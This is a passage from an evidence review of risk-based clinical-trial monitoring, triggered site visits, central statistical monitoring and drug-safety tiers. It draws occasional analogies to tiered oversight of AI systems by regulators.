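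Brosteanu and colleagues attribute much of the high violation rate to the protocols. When they wrote the audit manuals, they found rules that were needlessly complex, ambiguous, or so specific that they clashed with normal hospital practice. Complicated rules about which other drugs patients could take accounted for 89 violations, mostly in one trial. Some violations broke the wording of a rule without defeating its purpose, and the auditors found no positive evidence that anyone had been entered into a trial without knowing it. More serious violations included 227 cases in which staff ignored a rule for changing the treatment, and another 166 in which they did the test for whether a change was needed late or not at all.

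Monitors usually visit after a mistake has happened, so they can only record errors that can't be undone, such as a wrong dose. Monitoring did help with errors that sites could still correct. By the time of the audit, 69% of the consent problems that monitors had reported were resolved. But there was no sign that monitoring prevented mistakes, because patients who joined a site later did not consistently have fewer violations than those who joined earlier. In some trials, monitors reported systematic problems, but the response was too weak to fix them. Doubling the visits would not have helped in those trials, or in trials where the protocol was too complicated for staff to follow.

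One result favours heavier monitoring. The auditors found 290 serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all. Sites had never reported 18% of these events under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under the lighter plan. That is about 3 unreported events per 100 audited patients under extensive monitoring and nearly 6 under the lighter plan. These are raw figures from trials of different sizes, but the difference has a simple explanation. A monitor who reads every file finds the missing event, and the site then reports it late. The main result does not show this benefit because it counts late and missing reports alike.

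### What leaving out K1 means

ADAMON excluded the highest-risk class, K1, so it provides no evidence that heavy monitoring of high-risk trials works or that it could be safely reduced. The argument for heavy monitoring is based on how badly patients in those trials could be hurt, but ADAMON didn't measure whether the extra visits reduced that harm.

ADAMON also provides little evidence on whether the risk classes are useful. The lighter plan did no worse in K2 or K3, so a sponsor who ignored the classes and cut monitoring equally in all 11 trials might have done just as well. A direct test of tiering would give both arms the same monitoring budget, divided by risk in one and evenly in the other.

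The risk classes may not predict errors. University Hospital Basel used a scheme based on ADAMON's for 43 studies, in which monitors recorded 2,961 problems over 214 visits. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues, 2017) found that studies in the high-risk class tended to have fewer problems than the others. The evidence is weak because only nine studies were in that class, the researchers judged the pattern by looking at charts, and monitors often left out errors that staff corrected on the spot. But the finding is plausible, because the class depends heavily on how dangerous the treatment is, while the number of errors seemed to depend on things such as staff experience and whether the study had an electronic database. At Basel those two factors could change the length of a visit but not the risk class.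 For the expected-harm rule, this means the class may be a fair guide to how much harm a fault would do but a poor guide to how likely a fault is.

### OPTIMON and the pooled estimate

The second trial of tiered monitoring, OPTIMON, was less reassuring. Klatte (2022) describes it in *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*, which reprints the 2021 review she led for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. OPTIMON's researchers randomised 83 sites in 22 studies, 15 of them randomised trials and the rest observational. They could analyse 759 patients, less than half as many as in ADAMON, at 68 sites.

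In OPTIMON, 40% of patients at the lightly monitored sites still had a major violation after monitoring, against 34% at sites where monitors checked everything. The adjusted analysis gave a relative difference of 8% in favour of full checking. The upper confidence limit was 22%, above the 11% margin, so the trial did not show that lighter monitoring was non-inferior. It did not show that lighter monitoring was worse either, because the data were consistent with both a trivial difference and a serious one. Full checking cost 3.4 times as much in travel and monitors' time.

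The difference came mainly from eligibility. Under the lighter plan, 12% of patients had a major eligibility violation, compared with 6% under full checking. Consent violations were less common under the lighter plan, at 7% compared with 10%. The lighter plan included a remote check of each consent form before the patient enrolled, when staff could still correct it. For consent, this early check seems to have worked better than a more thorough one several weeks later.

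Cochrane's summary of the review, *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, combines the results of ADAMON and OPTIMON into a risk ratio of 1.03 for major violations (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). A ratio above 1 favours extensive monitoring. If 40 of every 100 patients had a major violation under extensive monitoring, the best estimate for risk-based monitoring would be 41, with a plausible range of 32 to 53. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate and describes risk-based monitoring as "not inferior". The interval hardly supports that description, since many sponsors would object to 13 more patients in every 100 having a major violation. In the full review, Cochrane is more careful and explains that more studies would be needed to formally demonstrate non-inferiority.

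More studies may be slow to come. Klatte and her co-authors searched for every prospective comparison of monitoring strategies up to March 2021 and found only eight, though sponsors run many trials each year and all of them need some monitoring. One of the eight tested whether a visit to open a site helped the site recruit patients. That study found no clear benefit, but the sponsor ended it early.

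### What annual visits found in START

START was an international trial of when to begin HIV treatment. In *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020) randomised 196 START sites to annual on-site monitoring visits or to none. Statisticians centrally monitored incoming data from every site, and site staff did local checks twice a year, which included comparing trial data with medical records. The study therefore tested what annual visits add to already substantial monitoring.

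Over the trial, 6.4% of participants at the visited sites had a recorded major violation, compared with 3.8% at the other sites (odds ratio 1.7, confidence interval 1.1 to 2.7). The rate was probably higher at the visited sites because the visitors found violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden, not because the visits caused more of them.

This follows from how the researchers counted violations. ADAMON sent independent auditors to both arms, but START recorded only the violations that each arm's own monitoring found. Random assignment should have made the two groups of sites similar at the start, and an annual visit is unlikely to make staff enrol more ineligible patients. If the true violation rate was the same in both groups, central and local checks missed at least two in five of the participants with violations. The share would be higher if the visitors also missed some violations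 or if their visits prevented some.

The biggest relative difference was again in eligibility violations, which affected 12 participants at visited sites and one at the others (odds ratio 12.2, with a very wide interval of 1.8 to 85.2). Late reports of severe events and unplanned hospital stays affected 34 participants at visited sites and 19 at the others. Consent violations were the most common, affecting 56 participants at visited sites and 41 at the others, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance. The consent problem was usually a missing copy of the latest signature page, and when the coordinating centres followed up, they found nobody who had not properly consented.

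The estimate has weaknesses. Klatte points out that nobody independently checked what the unvisited sites had missed, so chance may explain part of the difference. Monitors also looked for consent violations differently across sites, and the researchers had to change their definition before the analysis. Site staff, not visiting monitors, first noticed 38% of the eligibility violations.

The visits cost about $2 million, of which roughly $1.2 million paid for 16,599 hours of work and the rest for international travel. Without the visits, about 79 of the 2,107 participants at the visited sites would be expected to have a recorded violation, but 134 did, so each additional participant with a violation cost about $37,000 to find. Given the kinds of problems the visits uncovered, Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits had limited value for START. This is a reasonable judgement about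 one trial with good central monitoring, but a sponsor testing a more dangerous drug might think it worth paying $37,000 to learn that it had enrolled someone who should not have received the drug.

Together, START and the other two trials suggest that lighter monitoring catches errors a site repeats but can miss isolated ones. A monitor who checks one patient in five will see that a site measures every patient's blood pressure wrongly, but has an 80% chance of never opening the file of a single ineligible patient. Isolated errors account for the extra eligibility violations in OPTIMON and START and probably for the unreported adverse events in ADAMON. ADAMON doesn't fully fit this pattern, since it found no excess of eligibility violations under lighter monitoring.

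### Checking only the key data

A sponsor can verify less data at each visit instead of visiting less often. In targeted source data verification, monitors check only key data, such as consent, eligibility, the main endpoint and serious adverse events, against the medical records.

A French study called MONITORING compared full checking with targeted checking of key data, using 126 patients from six trials. Monitors checked the same forms both ways, and data managers then cleaned both sets of data. Taking the fully verified database as correct, the researchers found that targeted checking left errors in 1.47% of all the data and 0.78% of the key data. The true difference between the methods may be a little larger, because monitors may have corrected mistakes they noticed in other data while checking the key data.

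Targeted checking didn't save money, however. Klatte reports that it cut monitors' work from 317 hours to 140, but data managers had to send the sites 587 more queries about errors the monitors no longer caught. At half an hour each, these queries took 294 hours, and targeted checking cost €3,081 more than full verification. By these figures, it saves time only if staff can settle a query in less than about 18 minutes. Savings from lighter checking may therefore be smaller than they appear, and neither ADAMON nor OPTIMON counted the extra work at the coordinating centre.

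Later studies tend to support the earlier findings, but their evidence is weaker. *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023) compares more than two million data points from four trials. Errors were slightly more common overall under risk-based monitoring, at 0.40% compared with 0.37%. They were less common in the major efficacy data, at 0.15% compared with 0.28%, and the difference in the major safety data could have been due to chance. These results are consistent with monitors having moved their effort to the data that matter most.

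But the researchers did not randomly assign the trials to a type of monitoring. *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, part of a review of such studies, shows that only one of the four trials had risk-based monitoring, so any other difference between that trial and the rest could explain the result. The "classic" monitoring in the other three was also partial, with complete verification for only a quarter of the patients and the first ten at each site. The researchers urged caution because error rates varied among the classic trials.

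Two Japanese studies have similar limits. In *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan*, monitors checked all the data at some sites of a diabetes trial and only part of it at others. When they later checked the rest, they found no high-risk data to correct. But the sponsor had chosen which sites to check partially based on their risk, and the trial had only 67 patients. *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring and potential benefits* (2024) describes a method in which staff photograph the medical records and a monitor reads them remotely. With eight patients, the monitor could have detected all 53 errors in the critical data. But staff typically took 80 days to upload the photographs, instead of the intended two weeks after a patient's visit, and an error in a drug dose could do a lot of damage in that time.

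*A study to compare two different approaches used for remote monitoring* (2023) registers a randomised trial that assigns sites either to upload documents to a shared drive or to show them on a video call, so it compares methods of monitoring rather than amounts. Trial Forge's *Effects of enhanced monitoring and training of trial sites* describes a more relevant test, of whether more monitoring and training make sites follow a treatment protocol better, but lists it as an idea in development. Neither adds much to the 2021 evidence. In low-risk and intermediate-risk trials, lighter monitoring seems to leave about as many major violations as heavier monitoring, though the evidence on eligibility and unreported adverse events remains uncertain.

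### Rare failures, fraud and the highest risks

Even a large trial of monitoring has too few sites to provide much evidence about catastrophic failures. Suppose heavy monitoring misses a grave failure at 1% of sites and light monitoring misses one at 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 sites in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. ADAMON's auditors visited 76 sites in one arm and 80 in the other.

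Counting patients with at least one major violation also gives a misdated signature the same weight as an unreported death, so a small difference in the total can hide a large difference in the most serious violations. In a 2005 study of a European registry of children's heart surgery, listed in the appendix, verified and unverified data did not differ statistically, but the unverified data omitted seven deaths.

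Fraud is harder still to study this way. Wyman Engen and colleagues looked for it and found none at 99 visited sites, but by the rule of three, that result would fit a true rate of up to about 3% of sites, even if the visitors never missed a case. They could have missed some, since forged records can match the trial forms. Most of this evidence also comes from academic trials, where inventing patients brings in less money. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* found that checking the records made no difference to that trial's main conclusions. Its authors caution that the trial didn't pay sites per patient and offered no obvious incentive for fraud, so the result may not hold for commercial trials, which often pay investigators well for each patient they enrol.

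Sites in both arms of ADAMON also knew that they would be audited. This may have discouraged misconduct and made light monitoring look safer than it would be without an audit. The sites were not told which monitoring plan they were on. Under a permanent scheme, staff would learn how rarely anyone visits, and some might behave like the firms in the light group of Harrington's model.

No one has randomised the highest risk classes. ADAMON left out K1, and Brosteanu and colleagues describe OPTIMON as covering only the lower three of its four risk levels. Every site in the three large trials also had some central monitoring, so none of the trials tested light visits alone. An AI regulator could run similar trials in its lower tiers by randomly assigning some systems to lighter audits and later sending independent auditors to both groups. This would be much harder in the top tier. Random assignment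 to light checking would be difficult to defend for a model that might help someone build a weapon, and so few developers make such models that a trial could detect only a very large effect.

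## Whether warning signals find the sites with problems

Lighter monitoring is safe only if the remaining visits go to the sites that need them. ADAMON and START compared amounts of monitoring, so they could not show how well sponsors can identify those sites. Sponsors mostly rely on two kinds of warning signal. The first is preset triggers, where monitors visit the sites that set off the most. The second is central statistical monitoring, where software flags sites whose data look unusual compared with other sites' data.

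### How TEMPER tested triggers

In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested triggers by also visiting sites the triggers had not flagged. Their study, TEMPER, ran inside three large cancer trials whose organisers already used triggers to decide where to send monitors.

Each trial had between 10 and 17 triggers. A site might set one off by returning fewer than 80% of its expected forms, by leaving more than half of its missing or queried data unresolved for over three months, or by treating a patient whose test results were out of range. An unusually low or high rate of serious adverse events could also count. Staff could also record a "general concern", for instance after a worrying exchange with a site. The trial team reviewed the sites' total scores every three to six months, sometimes more often, and usually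 chose to visit the sites with the highest scores.

For each flagged site, an algorithm picked a comparison site in the same trial with a much lower score but a similar number of patients and a similar time since its first patient joined. Monitors visited both sites, usually within four weeks of each other, and made the same planned checks, though they would not normally have visited the comparison site at that point. They graded a finding as critical if it could seriously affect patients' rights or safety or cast doubt on key data, and as major if the potential damage was smaller. Problems the trial team already knew about did not count. A committee reviewed the grades without knowing which sites the triggers had flagged.

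| Sites with at least one new finding | Flagged (42 sites) | Unflagged (42 sites) | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major or critical, main analysis | 88.1% | 81.0% | 7.1 (−8.3 to 22.5) |
| Major or critical, leaving out re-consent | 85.7% | 59.5% | 26.2 (8.0 to 44.4) |
| Major or critical, leaving out all consent findings | 69.0% | 45.2% | 23.8 (3.3 to 44.4) |
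| Critical only | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |

### Two readings of the result

The main analysis and the one below it differ only in whether they count late re-consent. When new safety information about a drug appears, a trial may require patients to sign an updated consent form, and many sites were late in getting the signatures. Leaving out these findings reduced the number of sites with a major or critical finding from 37 to 36 among flagged sites and from 34 to 25 among unflagged sites, because monitors had found nothing else that serious at the sites removed. Late re-consent was common at both flagged and unflagged sites, so counting it hid a difference between them in other problems.

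The high rate of findings at unflagged sites also left little room for a difference to show. Stenning and colleagues had planned for major or critical findings at about 70% of flagged sites and 40% of unflagged ones, a gap of 30 points. But 81% of unflagged sites had such findings, so the gap would have been only 19 points even if every flagged site had them too.

The analysis without re-consent is arguably the fairer test of the triggers. The reviewing committee recommended it before anyone had compared the groups, because the updates typically described minor changes in side effects that sites could have passed on without a new signature. The committee didn't know which sites were flagged, so it could not have chosen the exclusion to favor the triggers. The flagged group also included some lower-priority sites that the trial teams would not normally have visited at that point, which may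 have made the triggers look weaker than they are.

A sceptic could reply that the researchers had committed to the main analysis, and that patients still taking a drug should hear about its risks promptly. Visits to flagged sites also had slightly more staff, who knew the site was under suspicion and may have looked harder. The bigger problem for triggers is that even in the favourable analysis, monitors found something major or critical at six in ten unflagged sites.

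On this evidence, triggers make a visit more likely to be worthwhile, but they don't identify sites that a sponsor can safely leave alone. If re-consent findings are excluded, a sponsor visiting 100 flagged sites would find a major or critical problem at about 86 of them, compared with about 60 of 100 unflagged sites. That gain is much smaller than in the example of 1,000 AI systems, where sorting more than tripled the number of faults found. None of the findings in either group threatened a trial's results, so TEMPER provides little evidence about whether triggers would catch a problem that serious.

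### Which triggers were informative

Slow answers to data queries, protocol deviations and general concern were the only triggers even modestly associated with what monitors found. Stenning and colleagues did not correct for testing many triggers, so some of these associations may be due to chance. High recruitment and late forms, which sponsors commonly use as triggers, had no clear value. Unusual rates of serious adverse events were too rare to assess.

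Trial staff also rated the sites before the visits, and their ratings did not clearly predict the findings either. Staffing at the site may have been more informative. Major and critical findings were less common where the research nurse did more of the trial's jobs. They tended to be more common where the lead doctor did more of them, but this link was weaker. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that sponsors may be overlooking useful information they could get by asking.

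Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, reviewed TEMPER's 312 major and critical findings to see whether a site visit had been necessary. They judged that feasible changes could have prevented 306 of them or revealed them through central monitoring. For example, a coordinating centre could check a copy of each consent form before the patient enters the trial. The figure of 306 is a best case, because it rests on the researchers' own judgement and a survey that 87 of 450 people answered, and nobody tested all the proposed changes together.

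The other six findings were events or medicines that sites had reported wrongly or not at all, including a life-threatening reaction recorded as grade 2 instead of grade 4. Three came from flagged sites and three from unflagged ones. Six cases are too few to prove much, but such errors are generally hard to detect from central data. If staff wrongly answer "no" when a form asks whether a serious event occurred, the data look normal and don't activate a trigger.

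### Sites picked by statistics

Statistical monitoring did better in an earlier, smaller study. In *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015) sent a senior monitor to 21 sites of a large international trial. Statistical monitoring had picked 12 of them. The nine comparison sites had low statistical scores, but the trial's country teams suspected they might have problems. The monitor found something wrong at 11 of the 12 picked sites and at two of the other nine.

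A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and the statistics outperformed the suspicions of people who knew the sites. The outcome also came from visits rather than the software's own scores, so regression to the mean, discussed below, doesn't affect it. But nearly all the findings were minor signs of "sloppy practice". Only one site had serious findings. The statistics had picked it, but one in 12 against none in nine is no evidence of a difference. In their short conference abstract, Knott and colleagues do not report whether the monitor knew which sites the statistics had picked.

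Different tools may also pick different sites. Hein, Rantou and Schuette (2019), in *Comparing methods for clinical investigator site inspection selection*, tested several on data from five applications to the FDA. Rankings from a commercial statistical tool and from the FDA's own risk score, which is based on expert opinion, had an average correlation of 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In one application the correlation was −0.41. Models trained on past inspections did no better overall, and no method was clearly the most accurate. The tools may detect different problems, but a sponsor's choice of tool still largely determines which sites it visits.

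### Verification bias

Suppose 20 of a trial's 100 sites have serious problems. The warning signals flag 15 sites, and monitors visit only those and find serious problems at ten. The sponsor can see that two-thirds of the flags were right, but not that the signals missed half of the sites with serious problems, because nobody visited the other 85 sites. This is verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines which cases get the check that would show whether the test was right.

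Monitors could correct the estimate by also visiting some unflagged sites at random, which inspection theory supports for other reasons. If they visited 17 of the 85, they would expect to find two bad sites. Because they would have visited one site in five, they would multiply by five and estimate that ten were missed. This estimate would be rough, with about a 9% chance that the sample would contain none of the ten. A regulator that audits only the AI systems named in incident reports would have the same problem and could use the same correction.

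In *Central site monitoring* (Lindblad, Manukyan and colleagues, 2014), the FDA gave independent analysts the data from four drug applications, two of which had failed inspection, without telling them which two. The analysts identified both. They also assigned their highest level of concern to five of the six sites where inspectors had found serious problems. The sixth had poor records of the trial drug, and the analysts had no data on those records.

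But the FDA had inspected only 21 of the 413 sites, and it chose them after a preliminary look at the submitted data. A site with a serious problem but normal-looking data was probably less likely to be inspected, and nobody knows how many such sites were among the other 392. The "five out of six" result therefore applies to the kind of site that inspectors already thought worth visiting. Hein and colleagues had a similar problem, because the FDA had used its own risk score when choosing sites to inspect in three of their five applications.

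Serious problems were also unusually common in Lindblad's sample, affecting 29% of inspected sites. Hein and colleagues put the usual figure for the FDA's worst rating at about 1%. At that rate, a test that caught 83% of the bad sites and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones would produce about six false alarms for every correct flag.

TEMPER largely avoids verification bias because monitors also visited unflagged sites. In *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, a review of methods for choosing sites, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021) calculate that TEMPER's triggers caught 59% of the sites with major or critical findings, excluding findings about re-consent. But that figure depends on monitors having visited equal numbers of flagged and unflagged sites. Normally, monitors in these trials visited fewer than 10% of sites a year. If they visited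 the ten highest-scoring sites out of 100 and the same rates held, they would reach about nine of the 62 sites with such findings, or 14%.

### Improvement after a flag

*Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study, covering 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials. All the trials used software from CluePoints, which typically runs at least 500 statistical tests per site and combines the results into one inconsistency score. A score above 1.3 means that data this unusual would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the site were like the others. In 83% of cases, a site's score had fallen by the time the trial team closed the last warning about it.

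Some of this improvement would have happened anyway. A site can get a high score because of a lasting problem, bad luck such as a run of unusual patients, or both. The bad luck is unlikely to repeat, so the next score tends to be lower even if nobody does anything. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any group selected for its extreme values.

De Viron and colleagues discuss the problem and compare their results with two older trials that had no central monitoring. They calculated scores for those trials afterwards, and 56% of the 43 high-scoring sites had a lower score at the end (confidence interval 41% to 70%). They take the gap between 56% and 83% as a sign that monitoring helped, but urge caution because they had only two trials for comparison and no random assignment.

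The comparison also favours the monitored sites. The analysis left out sites whose only warnings were ones that trial teams had immediately dismissed as harmless, for example because the site treated sicker patients than the others. Nobody had removed such sites from the older trials, and there was no particular reason for their scores to fall. The endpoints also differ. A trial team may close a warning because the score has fallen, whereas the researchers measured the older trials at a fixed point, the end of the study. If the outcome is whether the score ended below 1.3, the gap shrinks to 64% against 49%.

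Some of the improvements were clearly real. At one site, the trial team's investigation found that staff had entered disease scores wrongly and misunderstood how to report the amount of drug dispensed. But the vendor's score measures how unusual a site's data are, not how many errors they contain. The vendor's software also produced both the warnings and the outcome, and all five authors work for the company or own its stock. A sponsor could test the claim properly by following up a random half of its less urgent warnings at once and the rest a few months later. Outside auditors would count the errors in both groups before the second half gets its follow-up.

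### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can avoid regression to the mean by planting errors in real data, since they then know which sites have a problem. *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials* (Tiikkainen, Collin and Koneswarakantha, 2026) used this method to test an open-source program, the Clinical Trial Anomaly Spotter, on data from 15 completed trials at three companies. The researchers first reassigned all patients to different sites to erase any real differences between sites. They then distorted the data at three randomly chosen sites, for instance by shifting every blood pressure reading, and repeated the exercise 100 times. They measured the share of distorted sites that the program flagged and the share of normal sites that it flagged by mistake.

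Comparing site averages caught almost all the severe distortions but raised many false alarms. A statistical model that allows for ordinary variation between sites did best overall and raised almost no false alarms, but for two of the six types of distortion it caught fewer than half of the distorted sites. One of these two types made each reading depend too closely on the one before, as might happen if staff invented values by adding a constant to the previous measurement. Problems are also hard to detect at small sites, because any statistical test has little data to use. About a fifth of the sites in these trials had fewer than three patients.

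Anyone can inspect this program, so the validation depends less on a vendor than the CluePoints study does, although Tiikkainen and colleagues work for drug companies, including Bayer, where the program originated. The validation's main weakness is that it is circular, because they designed the distortions to change the same six features that the program measures. They also made the distortions extreme, and had no collection of real sites with confirmed problems to test the program on. Enrolling ineligible patients, for example, might change none of the six features. Tiikkainen and colleagues also cite the CluePoints study as showing that statistical monitoring can improve data quality over time, but that study's comparison cannot support this conclusion.

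### How few methods anyone has validated

In a 2021 review, Cragg and colleagues found 30 reports of methods for spotting problem sites during a trial. Nine only described a method. Of the 21 that tested one, nine gave no information on whether the flagged sites had problems, and another described only selected cases. TEMPER was the only prospective study with a control group. The reviewers concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough to justify wider use.

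The most encouraging results concern fraud. In one set of studies in the review, researchers developed several fraud scores using a trial in which on-site monitoring had confirmed that some data were invented. At some thresholds, the scores correctly identified more than 80% of the fraudulent sites and more than 80% of the honest ones. In a second trial with no known fraud, one of these scores flagged only two of 180 sites. Another researcher had less success when he mixed data invented by three doctors into a real trial. His method detected one of the three affected sites and also flagged an honest one.

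Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, reviewed 24 papers and tabulated the data behind 13 that used established methods. Seven of the 13 used data with known fraud or errors, but researchers had altered the data themselves in four of those. The other three used unaltered trial data with problems that someone had already discovered, so they reveal little about how the methods would handle fraud hidden well enough to escape notice. Fronc and colleagues nevertheless call statistical monitoring the most efficient way to ensure safety and data quality in trials with many sites, although their review did not cover comparisons with on-site visits.

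Researchers are still proposing new signals faster than they test them. Bhattacharjee and Mukherjee (2026), in *Quantifying Eligibility Pattern Shifts*, propose flagging sites where unusually many patients only just meet the entry criteria. Eligibility is a sensible target because eligibility violations were among the problems that lighter monitoring seemed to miss in OPTIMON and START. So far, only simulations and a worked example support the proposal.

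*Evaluating the evaluators* recommends that companies and universities build shared reference datasets with defined errors. Sponsors could then compare tools on the same material, which none of the studies above allows. But the datasets would contain only the kinds of error their builders had thought to include.

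## How well drug-safety tiers have anticipated harm

The evidence on drug-safety tiers is observational. The researchers in TEMPER could test a warning signal by sending monitors to sites it had not flagged, but nobody can do this with a medicine on sale. Its harm happens in thousands of clinics and homes, and a regulator usually learns of it only if someone chooses to report it. Researchers therefore count reports, label changes and warnings, which depend on how hard people were looking as well as on how dangerous the drug was.

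### How many reactions go unreported

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* (Lexchin, 2015) cites a 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries, which found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The studies compared the number of reports with the number of reactions found, or expected, based on closer monitoring of hospitals or general practices.

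If 6% of cases are reported, 50 cases of liver failure produce three reports on average. The regulator sees only the reports, and three could also come from 25 cases at 12% reporting or 300 at 1%. The number of reports also varies by chance. If each of the 50 cases independently has a 6% chance of being reported, the regulator has about a 42% chance of receiving two or fewer reports and about a 5% chance of receiving none.

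The 94% is a median, and reporting varies widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes an older Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin, in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national reporting programme. In newer Australian studies, staff reported about 72% of severe skin reactions at one hospital, but fewer than half of anaphylaxis cases in two other groups of patients. One of those studies counted reports to the hospitals' own systems, which may not reach a regulator. These figures are too few and too local to show that reporting has improved in general.

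Some kinds of reaction are also more likely to go unreported than others. In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, doctors' main reasons for not reporting were that the reaction was already well known, that it was trivial, or that they weren't sure the drug had caused it. About 81% would probably report a serious, unknown reaction to a new drug. Voluntary reporting may therefore work better for strange new reactions than the 94% suggests. It should work worst when a drug raises the rate of a common illness, because a doctor who sees a heart attack in a 70-year-old has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

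### What the black triangle added

Segec and colleagues, most of them EMA staff, tested whether reports increase when a medicine gets the EU's black triangle. They used an interrupted time series to model the monthly number of reports for the 12 months before and after a medicine joined the list, adjusting for the season and the estimated number of people taking it. An effect could appear as an immediate jump in reports, which they expected, or as a change in the monthly trend.

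None of the 11 substances showed a statistically significant jump. The trends were mixed.

| Medicine | Main reason for the triangle | Change in monthly trend of reports (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Boceprevir | New substance | +10% (3 to 18) |
| Denosumab, sold as Xgeva | New biological medicine | +13% (4 to 22) |
| Telaprevir | New substance | +2% (−4 to 9) |
| Vemurafenib | New substance | −4% (−11 to 2) |
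| Fingolimod | New substance | −3% (−6 to 0) |
| Imatinib | Required safety study | +3% (−1 to 8) |
| Lenalidomide | Required safety study | +3% (−2 to 10) |
| Valproic acid | Required safety study | +1% (−3 to 6) |
| Natalizumab | Required safety study | −5% (−10 to −1) |
| Rivaroxaban | Required safety study | −5% (−8 to −3) |
| Varenicline | Required safety study | −16% (−21 to −10) |
| Denosumab, sold as Prolia | No triangle (comparison) | 0% (−6 to 7) |

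The best evidence that the triangle increased reporting is the difference between Xgeva and Prolia. Both contain denosumab, so news about the substance should have affected both, yet reports rose only for Xgeva, which had the triangle. But Xgeva is mainly for cancer patients and Prolia mainly for people with osteoporosis, so a new treatment guideline in cancer care would affect only Xgeva. The effect is also suspiciously large for a small symbol in a leaflet. Taken literally, a 13% monthly rise would bring reports after a year to about three times what the earlier trend implied, even allowing for the initial drop that the model estimates.

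Reports for natalizumab, rivaroxaban and varenicline fell, but probably not because the triangle discouraged them. Regulators often demand a safety study after a scare, when publicity has already pushed reporting up and some of the patients at highest risk are about to stop taking the drug. Reports would then fall with or without the triangle, much as a trial site's extreme score tends to fall after the site is flagged.

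Eleven substances are also a small and unusual sample. Segec and colleagues started with 79 that had been on sale for at least a year before listing, and dropped 68 because they drew too few reports. Most new drugs carry the triangle from their first day on sale, which leaves no earlier period for comparison, so the study could not test the triangle's main use. The intervals around the immediate effect are wide, and the one for telaprevir runs from a 65% fall in reports to a doubling. Boxes already in pharmacies kept their old leaflets, so 12 months may have been too short to see the full effect. Segec and colleagues suggest that regulators could introduce such a scheme in different regions at different times, or study what happens to reporting when a medicine leaves the list.

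A companion survey suggests why the effect might be small. In *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors*, Januskiene, Segec and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,918 replies from patients, clinicians and members of the public, nearly all in Europe. They found that 88% would definitely or probably report a reaction to a medicine with a black triangle, and 88% said the same of any new medicine, so the symbol may add little to the attention people already give new drugs. Among the 227 respondents who had reported a reaction to a medicine with the triangle, 37% said the symbol had influenced them.

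About half of the respondents had seen the triangle before. When shown the symbol and its explanatory sentence, 36% described the meaning correctly and 20% got it wrong. Some thought it marked a toxic drug or one sold without clinical trials, and at least one took it for a washing instruction. These people had chosen to answer a survey about drug safety, so the general public probably knows less.

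Smaller surveys had similar results. In *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* (Thorne, Bruggink and colleagues, 2018), 54% of 125 British cancer clinicians did not change their reporting when they saw a triangle. In *Physicians’ perspectives on adverse drug reactions in pediatric routine care*, only 14 of 127 doctors knew the symbol. *Regulation Awareness and Experience of Additional Monitoring among Healthcare Professionals in Finland* (Sandberg, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 234 clinicians. Half of those who knew about the scheme said it made them report more readily, but only 40% of those who knew about it and worked with patients usually knew which medicines it covered. Many wanted the information in their work software. A higher tier can't increase oversight much if the people who do the checking don't know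 which products are in it.

### Required studies as a heavier check

A regulator can also order a study, which doesn't depend on doctors noticing a symbol. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 cancer drugs. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must confirm the benefit afterwards. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 later had a safety action, such as a new warning, compared with 24 of the other 39.

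Mooghali and colleagues suggest that the extra analyses may have helped to find harm. That is plausible, but the FDA may have asked for them because it already suspected those drugs, which would then have had more safety actions anyway. Regulators have often not asked for such analyses. Of the 50 confirmatory trials in *Feasibility of Using Real-world Data to Emulate Postapproval Confirmatory Clinical Trials*, 32 looked only at whether the drug worked. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, also told the FDA to plan how to correct problems in its data on drugs already on sale.

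### Whether the approval route predicts later harm

If tiers at approval anticipated harm well, drugs in the higher tiers would have more safety problems after approval. Drugs that reached the market quickly are candidates for a higher tier because the evidence on them is thin. In *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*, Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues (2021) found that the main trials behind accelerated approvals had a median of 164 patients and a median length of 10 months. By the rule of three, a trial of 164 people can easily miss a reaction that affects fewer than about 1 in 55. For a large set of trials with about 5,000 patients, Lexchin puts that threshold at 1 in 1,700.

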